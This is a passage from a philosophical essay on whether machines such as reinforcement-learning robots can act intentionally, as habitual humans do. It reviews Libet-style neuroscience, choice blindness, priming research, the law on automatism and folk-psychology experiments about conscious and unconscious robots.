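Many researchers treat habits as model-free learning and goal-directed behaviour as model-based learning. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a standard reinforcement learning textbook that makes this comparison. But Collingwood (2025), in an Oxford thesis, points out that experimenters have used "habit" to mean a response that a situation triggers regardless of reward, while most modellers have used it to mean behaviour learned from differences between expected and actual reward. Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig built a model of habits in the experimenters' sense,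 in which repeating an action strengthens it directly and no value is stored. They report that it accounts for the main features of habits, including their persistence when an outcome loses its value.

If Miller and colleagues are right, Ashton and Franklin's comparison is inexact, but in a way that favours the machine. The model-free robot stops going to Mill Lane once it has earned nothing there a few times, whereas a pure habit would continue even without the reward. Yet most people would call the driver's habitual turns intentional, so it would be strange to exclude the robot only because it responds slowly.

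But the driver does not act only from habit. When she takes the exit to her old house, she soon notices and turns round, because she also has an idea of where she is going and can compare it with the road. The model-free robot has no such idea. Before the locker closed, her turns and the robot's may have come about in much the same way, but only she could have corrected hers on hearing that it had closed.

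### Butlin on agency and reasons

Even if the model-free robot does not act intentionally, it seems to do more than a falling tile. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, tries to explain the difference. He starts from Dretske's view that action is behaviour governed by thought, and that learning makes this possible. Suppose a bird learns to peck at red pellets. Some state of its visual system correlates with red pellets, and the bird comes to peck when it is in that state, partly because of this correlation. For Dretske, the state now represents the pellets, and the pecking is an action.

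Butlin objects that, by this standard, some systems that only sort pictures would count as agents. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to output "panda" when it was in an internal state that correlated with pictures of pandas. It meets Dretske's conditions but pursues no goal. Its answers don't affect which picture it sees next, and during training it received the correct answer for each picture separately.

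Reinforcement learners are different because their actions change what happens next, and they can learn to use this. Butlin's example is a method called Q-learning, which updates the value of an action using this error:

reward + discount factor × value of the best next action − old value of the action

Now suppose turning left earns nothing but takes the robot to a bridge, and the robot has already learned that crossing the bridge earns 10 points. With a discount factor of 0.9, which makes later rewards count for slightly less, its first left turn produces an error of 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9. If it again learns at a rate of 0.2, the value of turning left rises from 0 to 1.8. Over many trips, the robot comes to turn left because doing so leads to the bridge. Butlin calls such behaviour instrumental and thinks it makes reinforcement learners agents in a minimal sense.

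In *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, Butlin (2023) later makes a stronger claim only for systems that use a model to search ahead, arguing that they can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. If the model is what makes this possible, and if Davidson was right that acting intentionally means acting for a reason, then the model-based robot has a much better claim to act intentionally than the model-free one. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) sets a higher standard for agency itself, the ability to model what one's actions would lead to, and by that standard the model-free robot would not even be an agent.

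That seems too strict. The model-free robot turns left because left turns have been rewarded, which distinguishes it from AlexNet and the tile. But its behaviour fits Schlosser's description of goal-directed but unintentional acts at least as well as it fits Ashton and Franklin's claim.

### What a machine without a conscious past would need

Schlosser's definition is a precise version of the reply that habits are intentional only because of earlier conscious decisions. Read strictly, it excludes any machine that has never had a conscious intention, which puts the robot in the same position as the person with the absorbed stereotype.

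A defender of the parity argument has to relax her conditions for intention if she wants to include the robot. She could drop the requirement of a conscious history and keep only accessibility, and the example of the employee outside the meeting room gives her some reason to do so. A machine would then need an intention that it could report and use in further planning. The theatre's agent might qualify, since it can consult the entry about the van when someone asks what it is doing on Thursday. A model-based robot might also qualify if it had a suitable way of reporting its plan. The model-free robot would still fail, because it stores no goal that it could report.

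She could also drop the accessibility requirement and require only that a representation of a goal initiates and guides the act. More machines would then count as acting intentionally, but she would have to accept that the person with the stereotype is rude on purpose. The change might not help Ashton and Franklin, since it is doubtful whether a table of values represents any goal.

Or she could keep Schlosser's definition and point out that by "conscious" he means access consciousness, which he ties to global workspace theory. On that theory, a mental state becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it to many other systems at once. Engineers could presumably build something similar. A robot could plan its first trips in a workspace that its speech, memory and steering all draw on, and later run the same route from a stored routine. Its habit might then have the kind of history that Schlosser's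 definition requires. On this reading, whether a machine could act intentionally out of habit depends on how its developers design and train it.

This option requires accepting that access without experience is enough. Schlosser argues that a conscious state contributes to action only through its functional role, even when that role depends on how the state feels. But this doesn't settle whether anything could play the full role of a conscious intention without any experience. Someone who accepts Searle's connection principle would say that the robot's workspace contains no intentions.

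### Automatism in criminal law

Courts have had to decide when automatic behaviour counts as something a person did. A defendant who pleads automatism claims that his body moved without his control, as in a convulsion. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the acquittal of Kenneth Parks, who had driven more than 20 kilometres to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law. His defence was that he had been asleep throughout.

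Ordinary absent-mindedness is not a defence. The Model Penal Code, which many American states have drawn on, treats a movement as voluntary if it is a product of the person's effort or determination, "either conscious or habitual". An English case is even closer to the example of the driver and her exit. A lorry driver steered along the hard shoulder of a motorway and hit a parked van, killing two people. An expert witness testified that long, monotonous roads can put people into a trance-like state of "driving without awareness", and the jury acquitted him. In 1993 the Court of Appeal ruled that the jury should not have considered automatism, because the defence requires a total loss of voluntary control and the driver had still been steering.

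These rulings concern whether an act was voluntary, which is a weaker condition than being intended. They are also hard to reconcile, since Parks must have controlled his car too. One possible explanation is that the lorry driver could presumably have regained awareness and corrected his course, while Parks, if he was asleep, could not.

Part of the reason for excusing Parks is that the killing had nothing to do with what he wanted when awake. That reason doesn't apply to the model-free robot, which has no waking state and no other goals that its behaviour could conflict with. This weakens the comparison a sceptic might draw between a machine without consciousness and a permanent sleepwalker. The robot also differs from the lorry driver, because nothing in it can take over from the routine. An engineer could change this by adding a planner that monitors the stored routine and takes over when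 the depot sends news. Schlosser describes human action in much the same way, with System 1 supplying the usual response and System 2 stepping in when something is new or difficult. A robot with such a planner would resemble the driver much more closely than a model-free agent working alone does.

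## How much human action begins outside awareness

The parity argument starts from the premise that many human acts have unconscious causes. This premise can be read as any of four claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another. The table applies each claim to the driver who takes her exit during a conversation.

| Claim | What it means for the driver |
|---|---|
| Unconscious trigger | Something she was not aware of, such as a glimpse of the sign, made her turn at that moment. |
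| Hidden reasons | She does not know why she took this exit. She thinks it is quicker, but she is really avoiding a street where she once had an accident. |
| Automatic execution | She did not consciously control the details, such as how far she turned the wheel. |
| No conscious effect | No conscious intention, then or earlier, made any difference to what she did. |

Automatic execution is the best supported and least controversial of the four claims. In 1998 Pierre Fourneret and Marc Jeannerod asked people to draw a straight line towards a target while watching a screen instead of their hand. A computer tilted the line on the screen by up to 10 degrees, so people had to move their hand off to one side to keep the line straight. They did this easily, but believed their hand had moved more or less straight ahead. However, they had consciously decided to draw the line.

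### Libet's clock

The modern dispute began with an experiment that Benjamin Libet and three colleagues published in 1983. Participants watched a spot of light circle a clock face every 2.56 seconds and flexed a wrist or finger whenever they felt like it. Afterwards they said where the spot had been when they first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity that precedes voluntary movements.

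In Libet's experiments, the build-up of brain activity began on average 550 milliseconds before the muscles moved, but participants reported first being aware of wanting to move only 200 milliseconds before (Mele 2018, *Free Will, Moral Responsibility, and Scientific Epiphenomenalism*). Libet concluded that the brain had decided to act about a third of a second before the person knew of it. He thought the person still had time to consciously veto the movement.

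*Unconscious determinants of free decisions in the human brain* (Soon, Brass and colleagues, 2008) reported a much longer lead. People in a brain scanner pressed a left or right button whenever they liked, while a stream of letters on a screen served as the clock. A computer program could guess which button a person would press from activity in two regions, one at the very front of the brain and one further back. The press release carried by Informationsdienst Wissenschaft gives a lead of up to seven seconds, but the paper gives up to ten because the scanner's signal lags a few seconds behind brain activity.

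Predictions of a person's button presses from early brain activity were right only about 60% of the time, where chance would give 50%. In 2012 Martin Lages and Katarzyna Jaworska showed that a program could do about as well using only the person's previous presses. People who try to choose at random tend to avoid repeating themselves, so the early brain activity may partly reflect the last choice. Even if that activity does bias the next choice, it leaves the outcome so open that it can hardly be called a decision.

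In 2021 Moritz Braun, Janet Wessler and Malte Friese pooled experiments like Libet's and found the same order of events, but only six studies had measured the interval between the brain activity and the reported intention, and the estimate was very uncertain. People's reports of when they decided may also be inaccurate. William Banks and Eve Isham found in 2009 that people placed their decision later when a beep misled them into thinking they had pressed the button later. They seem to have worked out the time of the decision partly from the time of the act.

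It is also doubtful that participants were timing an intention. *No Intentions in the Brain* (Kalis, 2019) quotes Libet's remark that participants usually settled for the words "wanting" or "urge". Both words describe something weaker than an intention. Mele argues that any intention to flex probably arose close to the time participants reported, and that the activity at 550 milliseconds was at most an early step towards it.

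Even if Libet was right about the timing, his participants had consciously agreed to flex their wrists before the recording began, as *The performance of mind* points out. The paper argues that only their awareness of exactly when they would move came late. In Slors's terms, their agreement was the structuring cause of the movement, and the brain activity just before the movement was at most the trigger. Libet's experiment is therefore evidence for an unconscious trigger, but it does not show that conscious intentions have no effect.

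### Random fluctuations

Libet took the start of the readiness potential to be the moment at which the brain decides. Schurger, Sitt and Dehaene (2012), in *An Accumulator Model for Spontaneous Neural Activity Prior to Self-Initiated Movement*, proposed that nothing in particular happens at that moment. In their model the instruction to move at some point provides a weak, steady input to the motor system. Activity builds up, leaks away and fluctuates at random, and the person moves when it crosses a threshold:

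change in activity = (input − leak × activity) × time step + random noise

Suppose the input is 0.11, the leak is 0.5 and the threshold is 0.3. Without noise, the activity would level off at 0.11 ÷ 0.5 = 0.22 and the person would never move. Noise makes the activity vary around 0.22 until a run of upward fluctuations happens to carry it past 0.3, and the person moves.

The gradual build-up is then a result of how researchers average their recordings. They line up many trials at the moment of movement and look backwards. Every trial ends when activity reaches the threshold, so average activity is high just before the end and at its usual level a few seconds earlier. Someone who picked out every occasion on which a randomly moving share price first reached £10, and averaged the preceding weeks, would also see a smooth climb to £10. It would be wrong to conclude that the price was already certain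 to reach £10 when the climb began.

Schurger and colleagues then tested a prediction of the model. If someone interrupts people at random and tells them to move at once, they should respond fastest when activity already happens to be high. A second experiment confirmed this. Fast responses followed a slow drift in the same direction as the readiness potential, although participants could not have known that the interruption was coming.

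Noise may not be the whole explanation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) compared self-initiated actions with instructed ones. Brain activity varied less from trial to trial as either kind of action approached, but the decrease was larger before self-initiated actions. The accumulator model reproduced this pattern only when they added the assumption that noise decreases before a self-initiated action, which suggests some consistent preparation.

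In *Probing for intentions*, Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz (2025) examined whether people are aware of the build-up. They told 24 students to wait about three seconds and then press a key whenever they liked. On about half of the trials, a tone sounded first, and the students had to stop themselves from pressing and say whether they had been preparing to move. In the 20 students whose data were analysed, the readiness potential before the tone was much the same whether the answer was yes or no. It was clearly present only when the tone came too late for them to stop. Gavenas and colleagues think earlier studies linked the build-up to awareness because those studies included such late trials.

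Of the models compared, the one that fit best combined random accumulation with reports that depended on how the activity changed just after the tone. If that model is right, when people are asked whether they are preparing to move, they form their answer partly after hearing the question. One rhythm over the motor cortex was weaker before the tone when students said yes, but the statistical evidence for that difference was mixed.

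The noise model weakens Libet's argument, but it does not show that conscious decisions matter. *From Freedom From to Freedom To* asks what a conscious decision to move now would still contribute if random fluctuations determine when a person moves. A defender of conscious intention might answer that the person had a reason to move within the next few seconds but no reason to prefer one instant to another.

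### Choices that matter

Mele objects to generalising from Libet's experiment to decisions about whether to accept a job or cheat on one's taxes. People care about the outcome of those decisions and may reason about them at length, whereas nobody has a reason to flex a wrist now instead of half a second later. John-Dylan Haynes, who worked on the 2008 study, accepts part of this objection. He says in Why Evolution Is True's *The “free will” experiment* (2010) that choices between houses or jobs are hard to reproduce in a scanner.

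Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019), in *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, compared the two kinds of choice directly. Eighteen people saw the names of two charities and pressed a key to choose one. In some blocks of trials, the choice determined which charity would get $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whatever the person pressed. The screen and key presses were the same in both conditions.

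People took 2.33 seconds on average to make deliberate choices, which mattered, and 0.99 seconds to make arbitrary ones, which did not. Their deliberate choices agreed with ratings they had given earlier 91% of the time, compared with 52% for arbitrary choices. The usual readiness potential appeared before arbitrary choices but was absent or much weaker before deliberate ones. The activity sloped in the expected direction in 14 of 18 participants before arbitrary choices and in 5 of 18 before deliberate ones. A separate signal of hand preparation did not differ between the conditions, so the weaker readiness potential was not just a result of people preparing less.

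Maoz and colleagues extended the accumulator model to explain this. For an easy deliberate choice, the input was 0.23 for the preferred charity and 0.06 for the other. With a leak of 0.52 and no noise, activity would level off at about 0.44 (0.23 ÷ 0.52) for the preferred charity and 0.12 for the other, so only the preferred charity would cross the threshold of 0.3. For an easy arbitrary choice, the inputs were almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was nearly three times as strong. In the model, people's values therefore determined most deliberate choices, while chance largely determined the arbitrary ones.

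The sample was small, and the first statistical test for the absence of a readiness potential was inconclusive, though most of the other analyses supported it. The experiment also does not show whether deliberate choices begin consciously, because the brain might weigh the charities unconsciously in a region that the electrode did not pick up. But the result does challenge the assumption that findings about wrist movements hold for decisions people care about.

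### Reasons that people do not know

A person can make a fully conscious decision and still be wrong about why she made it. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described a stall where 52 shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings. The pairs were identical, yet 40% of shoppers chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. Shoppers explained their choice by the knit or sheerness of the stockings. When the experimenters asked whether position could have affected them, almost all denied it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by citing a cause that seems plausible, much as an onlooker would.

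In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to explain choices they had not made. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 13% of the swaps at the time. Counting everyone who later claimed to have suspected something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Some people justified their choice by citing features, such as earrings, that only the rejected face had.

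This effect, called choice blindness, shows that people, like language models, can give a fluent explanation without knowing the real one. It does not show that the participants lacked conscious reasons when they first chose. Someone might have preferred a face for its smile, forgotten this a few seconds later, and looked for something to say about the photograph in her hand.

Jonathan Haidt made a similar claim about morality in 2001. In his social intuitionist model, a quick, automatic intuition usually produces a moral judgement, and people then search for arguments to support it. He and his colleagues had told students about Julie and Mark, a brother and sister who sleep together once, use two kinds of contraception, enjoy it and keep it secret. Many students condemned the siblings, gave up each argument the interviewer rebutted, and still insisted that what the two had done was wrong.

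Some of those students may have had reasons after all. Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found in 2015 that many people do not believe the story's claim that the affair was harmless. Haidt also accepts that people sometimes change their minds through reasoning, especially when others argue with them.

Haidt's model is about judgements. A man who finds a wallet may judge immediately that it would be wrong to keep it, then keep it anyway after thinking about his rent. The model would explain how he reached his judgement but not what he did with the wallet. So it doesn't support what Brożek and Jakubiec, who cite it, say about actions.

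### Influences that people do not notice

Priming experiments seemed to show unconscious causes affecting behaviour. In 1996 John Bargh and colleagues had students rearrange words into sentences. Students whose words suggested old age, such as "Florida" and "bingo", walked down the corridor afterwards about 11% more slowly than others. In a later experiment, people who had seen words such as "win" and "achieve" found 26 words on average in a set of puzzles, while a control group found 21.5.

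Other researchers have failed to reproduce several of these results. In 2012 Stéphane Doyen and colleagues timed 120 walkers with infrared beams instead of a stopwatch and found no effect. In a second experiment the walkers slowed down, but only when the experimenters had been led to expect it, which suggests that the experimenters influenced them. Christine Harris and colleagues twice failed to reproduce the effect of the achievement words. A 2016 review of 133 priming studies by Evan Weingarten and colleagues found a small average effect, but such averages can be too high if journals mostly publish positive results.

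Lumer (2019), in *Unconscious Motives and Actions*, thinks some priming effects are probably real, though nobody can yet say which. He adds that such effects would be less dramatic than they sound. The students who walked slowly still meant to walk down the corridor, and only their speed changed. The people doing puzzles still consciously looked for words. Priming is also most likely to work when a person has little reason to prefer one option, because she would probably notice if it pushed her towards something she clearly disliked.

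In 2014 Ben Newell and David Shanks reviewed research on unconscious influences on decisions and found much of it unconvincing. They argued that a test of awareness must be reliable, ask about what actually affected the decision, come before people forget, and be sensitive enough to detect partial knowledge. Many well-known studies failed at least one of these requirements. In one popular card game, players seemed to avoid the losing decks before they knew which decks were bad. But when other researchers asked more detailed questions, they found that players knew a good deal about the decks by the time they played well.

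Newell and Shanks also reinterpreted the stocking study. Shoppers may have looked at the pairs from left to right and kept the latest one unless it seemed worse. A shopper who said she chose the last pair for its knit would then be telling the truth about how she decided, even if the knit was no better. Position would have affected only the order in which she compared the pairs. This reading is plausible, though the original study did not test it. It also shows how hard it is to prove that a person's real reason was hidden from her, because researchers first have to know what the real reason was.

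### Wegner's case against conscious will

In *The Illusion of Conscious Will* (2002), the social psychologist Daniel Wegner drew the most radical conclusion from such evidence. He compared the feeling of willing an act to a ship's compass, which shows the ship's course but does not steer. He based his case on Libet's timings and on cases in which people feel they are controlling an action when they are not, or control one without feeling that they are.

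Facilitated communication, a method meant to help people with severe speech difficulties, is a striking example of people acting without feeling that they are. A facilitator steadied the person's hand over a keyboard, and people who had hardly ever communicated seemed to type whole sentences. When experimenters in controlled tests in the 1990s showed the facilitator and the client different pictures, the typed word named the picture the facilitator had seen. Facilitators had been writing the messages themselves, many of them without knowing it.

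These cases challenge the ordinary view more than a slip of the tongue or a twitch does, because writing a sentence takes knowledge of language, attention to what came before and steady control of the hand. If people can do all this with no sense of doing it, it is fair to ask what that sense adds when they have it.

The feeling can also occur without the control. Mele describes an experiment by Wegner and Thalia Wheatley in which a participant and a confederate moved a computer mouse together over a screen of about 50 small objects. Both wore headphones, and sometimes the confederate forced the cursor to stop on an object whose name the participant had just heard. Participants rated these stops as more intended than stops on objects whose names they had not just heard.

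Wegner proposed that unconscious processes produce both the act and the thought of it. When the thought comes just before the act, fits it, and the act has no other obvious cause, people conclude that they willed it. He then argued that "it has to be one way or the other". Either automatic acts are rare exceptions in a life that conscious will directs, or automatic processes produce everything and the feeling of will is an addition.

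If Wegner was right, neither people nor machines would act from conscious will. The driver's conscious intention would not have caused her action, so the robot's lack of one would not distinguish it from her.

According to Mele, Wegner holds that all intentions are conscious. If so, and if conscious intentions never cause actions, then no intention ever causes an action. It would then be hard to see how anyone acts intentionally on an account like Davidson's, which requires intentional actions to have the right mental causes. This version of the parity argument would make the robot and the driver alike, but only because neither acts intentionally. To avoid this result, a defender of machine intentions has to allow for unconscious intentions.

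### Mele's reply

Mele rejects Wegner's choice between automatic and conscious causes of action. The fact that automatic processes produce some actions does not show that they produce all of them, and a single action may depend on both an automatic process and a conscious intention. For example, a facilitator who unknowingly typed had still consciously decided to sit down and take the client's hand.

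Some scientists argue that conscious intentions cannot cause actions because unconscious brain events cause those intentions. Mele answers that an intention can have a cause and still cause an action, just as lighting a fuse causes it to burn and the burning causes the firecracker to explode. He also argues that a conscious intention can cause an act even if an unconscious process could have produced the same act. In his example, Billy's sister drives him to work and he arrives at noon. Her driving got him there, even though his brother would have got him there at noon if she had not.

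Mele also doubts that the feeling of will has as little effect as Wegner's compass comparison suggests. If the feeling alerts someone to what she is about to do and she then tells a friend, it has affected what she says.

As positive evidence, Mele cites research on implementation intentions, which are plans that specify when and where to do something. In 1997 Sheina Orbell, Sarah Hodgkins and Paschal Sheeran studied women who intended to examine their breasts for lumps. All of those who wrote down a time and place at the researchers' request did the examination, compared with 53% of those who did not write a plan. In 2006 Peter Gollwitzer and Sheeran combined 94 tests of such plans and found an average effect of 0.65 standard deviations, which is medium to large by the standards of psychology.

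Effects outside the laboratory can be smaller. In 2011 Katherine Milkman and colleagues reported on a company's mailings about free flu vaccinations. About 33% of employees who received an ordinary reminder were vaccinated. The rate was about 4 percentage points higher among employees whose reminder had a space to write down a date and time. The researchers assigned the mailings at random, so the prompt caused the difference, though they could not check how many people used it.

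These studies are good evidence against the claim that conscious intentions have no effect. But they concern plans for later action, and when the time comes a person may act almost automatically, as the driver does when she stops for milk. They also cannot separate the conscious experience of planning from the brain activity that goes with it. Mele accepts that no experiment could separate the two, and he treats evidence that the brain activity has effects as evidence that the intention does too. A sceptic about conscious will might reply that the brain activity would have had the same effects without any experience.

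### Lumer's classification

Christoph Lumer thinks much of this debate wrongly treats all unconscious influences as one phenomenon. He counts behaviour as an action if an intention, which may be unconscious, causes it in the right way. He also uses a stricter sense of action that covers only what the conscious self controls. The table gives his verdicts.

| Influence | Example | Intentional? | Responsible and free? |
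|---|---|---|---|
| Priming of a conscious decision | Words about achievement make people work harder at a puzzle | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden motive in a conscious decision | The head of a hiring committee rejects the best candidate, who unconsciously reminds her of her former husband | The vote is, but the hidden aim is only unconsciously intentional | Less free; responsibility depends on the case |
| Automatic misreading | People avoid a drink with sugar from a bottle marked "not sodium cyanide" | Yes | Responsible, but slightly less rational |
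| Altered execution | People throw darts badly at pictures of someone they like | The throw is, the miss is not | Responsible for what they intended; the decision is free |
| Simple unconscious decision | A teacher absorbed in his lecture opens a window | Only unconsciously | Not free, and at most indirectly responsible |
| Unconscious decision with a hidden motive | Freud, reaching for a chair, puts his arms round a young woman | Only unconsciously | Not free, and at most indirectly responsible |
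| Sleepwalking | A sleeper walks round the house and returns to bed | Only unconsciously | Neither |

Lumer concludes that the newer discoveries change little, because they mostly affect small acts or details of acts. The most serious limits on responsibility come from sleepwalking and hidden motives, which people knew about long before priming was discovered. He leaves habits and other learned automatic behaviour for a separate article, so his conclusions do not cover the driver's exit. They also depend on his own theory that intentions are beliefs about which option is best, and on explanations he offers because he has no better ones.

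The teacher's case is the most useful for comparing people with machines. Nobody told him to open the window, and Lumer thinks the situation is too unusual for a learned routine to have produced the act. The teacher seems to have had an aim and found a way to achieve it while thinking about something else. On this account, he opened the window intentionally but without consciously deciding to.

Lumer thinks consciousness would have improved the decision. Like Schlosser, he relies on global workspace theory, and he points out that any system that receives a conscious thought may supply a reason against it. If the teacher had noticed what he was about to do, he might have remembered the roadworks outside. This argument supports a role for access consciousness but not phenomenal consciousness.

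But a definition that counts sleepwalkers as acting intentionally, even in a qualified sense, may be too broad. Few people would say that Kenneth Parks killed his mother-in-law on purpose if he was asleep. The teacher, like the lorry driver, could have noticed what he was doing and stopped, which may be why it seems more natural to say he acted on purpose.

### The one case that the parity argument needs

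The evidence clearly supports the view that people can carry out actions automatically. It also shows that people are sometimes wrong about their reasons, though not how often. Unconscious triggers are plausible for arbitrary movements, where the trigger may be little more than noise, but are less well established for choices people care about. Little evidence supports the claim that conscious intentions have no effect, and the research on planning counts against it. None of these experiments measures what share of all human action begins unconsciously. Psychologists have estimated that 5% of behaviour is under conscious control, but such estimates depend heavily on what they count as one piece of behaviour.

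However, a single clear case of an intentional act without conscious causes would establish the third step of the parity argument, even if such acts are rare. The case would count only if no earlier conscious decision led to the act.

The best-known experiments do not provide an example of an intentional act without a conscious intention. People who corrected a tilted line had decided to draw it, shoppers knew that they were choosing stockings, and Libet's participants had agreed to move their wrists. Facilitated communication comes closer, but the facilitators did not know that they were writing the messages, so it is doubtful that they wrote them on purpose. If Wegner's general conclusion is right, many acts have unconscious causes, but if he was also right that all intentions are conscious, none of those acts would be intentional.

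The teacher at the window might be the right example for the argument. Lumer counts the teacher's act as unconsciously intentional, while Schlosser's definition would probably exclude it, because the teacher neither consciously decided to open the window nor had a habit of doing so. More precise brain recordings might show that no conscious decision came before the act, but whether he did it on purpose would still depend on whether an intentional act has to be conscious.

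## Whether people think an intentional or free act must be conscious

Lumer's and Schlosser's definitions disagree about the teacher at the window. One way to choose between them is to ask which better fits the everyday concept of intentional action. Several philosophers and psychologists have asked ordinary speakers about agents described as acting without being conscious of something important, or without being conscious at all. They asked about free will and blame more often than about acting on purpose, so some of their results are only indirect evidence about intentional action.

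### Punching someone unseen

Shepherd (2014), in *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility*, reports three online experiments. In the first, 166 adults read about Jim, who has a neurological defect and is not conscious of anything on his right. His brain still takes in information from that side, so he correctly names an X or a Y that a neurologist shows him there, though he insists he is guessing. After Jim loses $100 to Larry at darts, Larry creeps up beside him and sneers, and Jim punches him on the nose. In one version Larry comes from the left, where Jim consciously sees him, and in the other he comes from the right.

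In the second experiment, with 144 people, Jim sees normally but has no conscious control over his left hand, which sometimes unbuttons his shirt while his right hand is buttoning it. He punches Larry with one hand or the other. In both experiments Jim was either a violent man who boasted about his fights or a pacifist, so that Shepherd could check whether it mattered that the punch was in character. Participants rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that Jim acted of his own free will, which puts the midpoint at 3.5:

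| Jim's character | Sees Larry | Does not see Larry | Hand he controls | Hand he does not control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent | 5.64 | 4.17 | 5.80 | 2.91 |
| Peace-loving | 5.06 | 4.21 | 5.37 | 2.14 |

(For the second and third experiments, the paper says that 1 meant strong agreement. But Shepherd treats high averages as agreement throughout, and the results would make little sense otherwise.)

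When Jim did not consciously see Larry, agreement fell but stayed above the midpoint. Shepherd also asked whether Jim punched Larry intentionally. He gives no separate figures but reports that the answers closely followed those about free will. So people were apparently fairly willing to say that Jim intentionally punched a man he did not consciously see.

But some of them may not have accepted the story. Of the 99 people who read that Larry was on Jim's blind side, 40 said Jim was aware that he was punching Larry. Their average for free will was 4.68, compared with 3.85 among the 59 who said he was unaware. The pattern resembles the one for Suzy and her front door, where the average among people who accepted that she was unaware was also only slightly above the midpoint. The 59 who said Jim was unaware also tended to deny that he had decided to punch Larry (their average was 3.00), though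 21 of them agreed that he had.

The much steeper fall in the second experiment is harder to interpret, because Jim has no conscious control of his hand in the story but may still have been aware of what it was doing. Participants may have thought that the hand hit Larry and that Jim did nothing. Shepherd admits this possibility, though he points out that the punch suited the situation and took a fair amount of motor control. In the story, the hand also sometimes does things Jim does not want, whereas the driver's hands take her where she wants to go.

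People blamed violent Jim for the uncontrolled punch (4.23) even though they denied that he acted of his own free will (2.91). They blamed peace-loving Jim less (3.20). Shepherd suspects that participants wanted to blame a man they disliked. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* cites evidence that people also tend to blame AI systems when doing so serves their interests. It is therefore risky to infer from blame alone that people think a person or a machine acted freely or on purpose.

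### Side effects

Disapproval can also influence how people use the word "intentionally". In 2003 Joshua Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two versions of a story about the chairman of a company. In one version, the chairman hears that a new programme will raise profits and harm the environment. He answers that he doesn't care about the environment and only wants the profit, and the programme goes ahead. Of the people who read this version, 82% said he harmed the environment intentionally. In the other version, the programme will help the environment instead, and 77% of readers said he did not help it intentionally. The chairman foresees the result and is indifferent to it in both versions. This difference in people's judgements is called the side-effect effect.

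Many philosophers take the effect to show that people can call a result intentional without thinking that the agent intended it. Mele and colleagues already doubted, on other grounds, that being intentional and being intended must go together, but they found that people rarely separate the two in everyday cases. In each of their eight stories, only 1 to 6% of responses treated an act as intentional but not intended, or the reverse.

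One of the stories resembles Libet's experiment. Debby watches a fast clock and presses a key whenever she feels like it, which produces a certain brain wave. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants' average agreement was 6.45 that she pressed the key intentionally and 6.35 that she intended to press it, but only 2.16 that she produced the brain wave intentionally. In a second sample, average agreement that she had an intention to press the key "right then" was 5.94, even though the story did not say that she had consciously settled on that moment. However, a referee pointed out to Mele and colleagues that each participant rated all eight stories and may have noticed a pattern.

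Greg, the driver who signals out of habit, also drives over an empty plastic bag that he notices but doesn't care about. This case is the closest match to Knobe's chairman. People were divided, with averages of 4.38 for "intentionally" and 4.2 for "intended". Filomena doesn't know that her old car is blowing fumes at a cyclist, and the average for "intentionally" in her case was 1.71.

These results do little to show that an intentional act need not be conscious. The chairman did not aim to harm the environment, but he knew the programme would harm it. He also intended to start the programme, which is enough for the moderate position that Bratman described. A machine with no intentions at all would not be in the chairman's situation. The side-effect effect also suggests that researchers studying whether people think a robot can act on purpose should ask about a harmless act, such as turning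 a corner. People might call a harmful act intentional partly because they disapprove of it.

### A machine that behaves like a person

Shepherd's third experiment comes closest to testing what people would think of Mr Y, the likeable android. In it, 179 adults read about future machines that have computers for brains but look, talk and act like human beings, so that only something like an X-ray can tell them apart. Some participants read that these machines actually feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate. The others read that the machines behave in the same way but do none of these things. In the story, a machine called Sal then notices that a man has left his wallet on a café table, and either returns or steals it.

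Agreement that Sal acted of his own free will averaged 4.98 when he was conscious and 2.97 when he was not. Whether he returned the wallet or stole it made no difference. Shepherd reports the same pattern for agreement that Sal decided to do it, was in control of his behaviour, and was responsible and deserved praise or blame.

This counts against the claim that folk psychology excludes machines, because Sal is a machine in both versions. Participants rated the conscious Sal about as free as the peace-loving Jim who saw Larry coming. Brożek and Jakubiec may be right that people would stop treating Mr Y as an agent, but the likely reason is that he feels nothing. If his friends learned that he was an android who did feel pain, many might go on treating him as before.

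The experiment is weaker evidence about intentional action, because Shepherd did not ask whether Sal took the wallet intentionally. He did ask whether Sal decided to take it, and in the studies behind the five-component model people often explained acting intentionally in terms of a decision. But the participants who read about the unconscious Sal had just read that such machines "do not *consciously* deliberate about what to do", and some may have taken this to mean that the machines don't deliberate at all. Shepherd also removed pain, emotion, colour vision and conscious deliberation together, so we can't tell from his results which of them mattered.

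Another complication is that 26 of the 94 people who read about the unconscious machine did not agree that it made sense to suppose something could be unconscious and still behave just like a human being, so it is hard to know what they had in mind when they rated its free will. Ratings of the unconscious Sal also varied a good deal (the standard deviation was 1.53), so a fair number of people must have agreed that he acted freely.

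### Feelings and reasons

Eddy Nahmias, Corey Hill Allen and Bradley Loveall ran similar studies, described in the volume edited by Feltz and colleagues. In one, they analysed the answers of 278 students who had read a story about robots that behave just like people. Depending on the version, the robots either felt pain, saw colours and experienced emotions, or only appeared to. Unlike Shepherd's story, this one did not mention conscious deliberation.

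The difference was much smaller than in Shepherd's experiment. Describing the robots as conscious raised ratings of free will by only 0.31 on a scale from 1 to 7, which was borderline statistically significant. It had no clear effect on ratings of moral responsibility, or on a set of ratings that included whether the robots could plan, deliberate and act for reasons. The last result is encouraging for defenders of machine intentions, because if acting intentionally means acting for a reason, as Davidson thought, then people may be willing to say that something without experiences can act intentionally.

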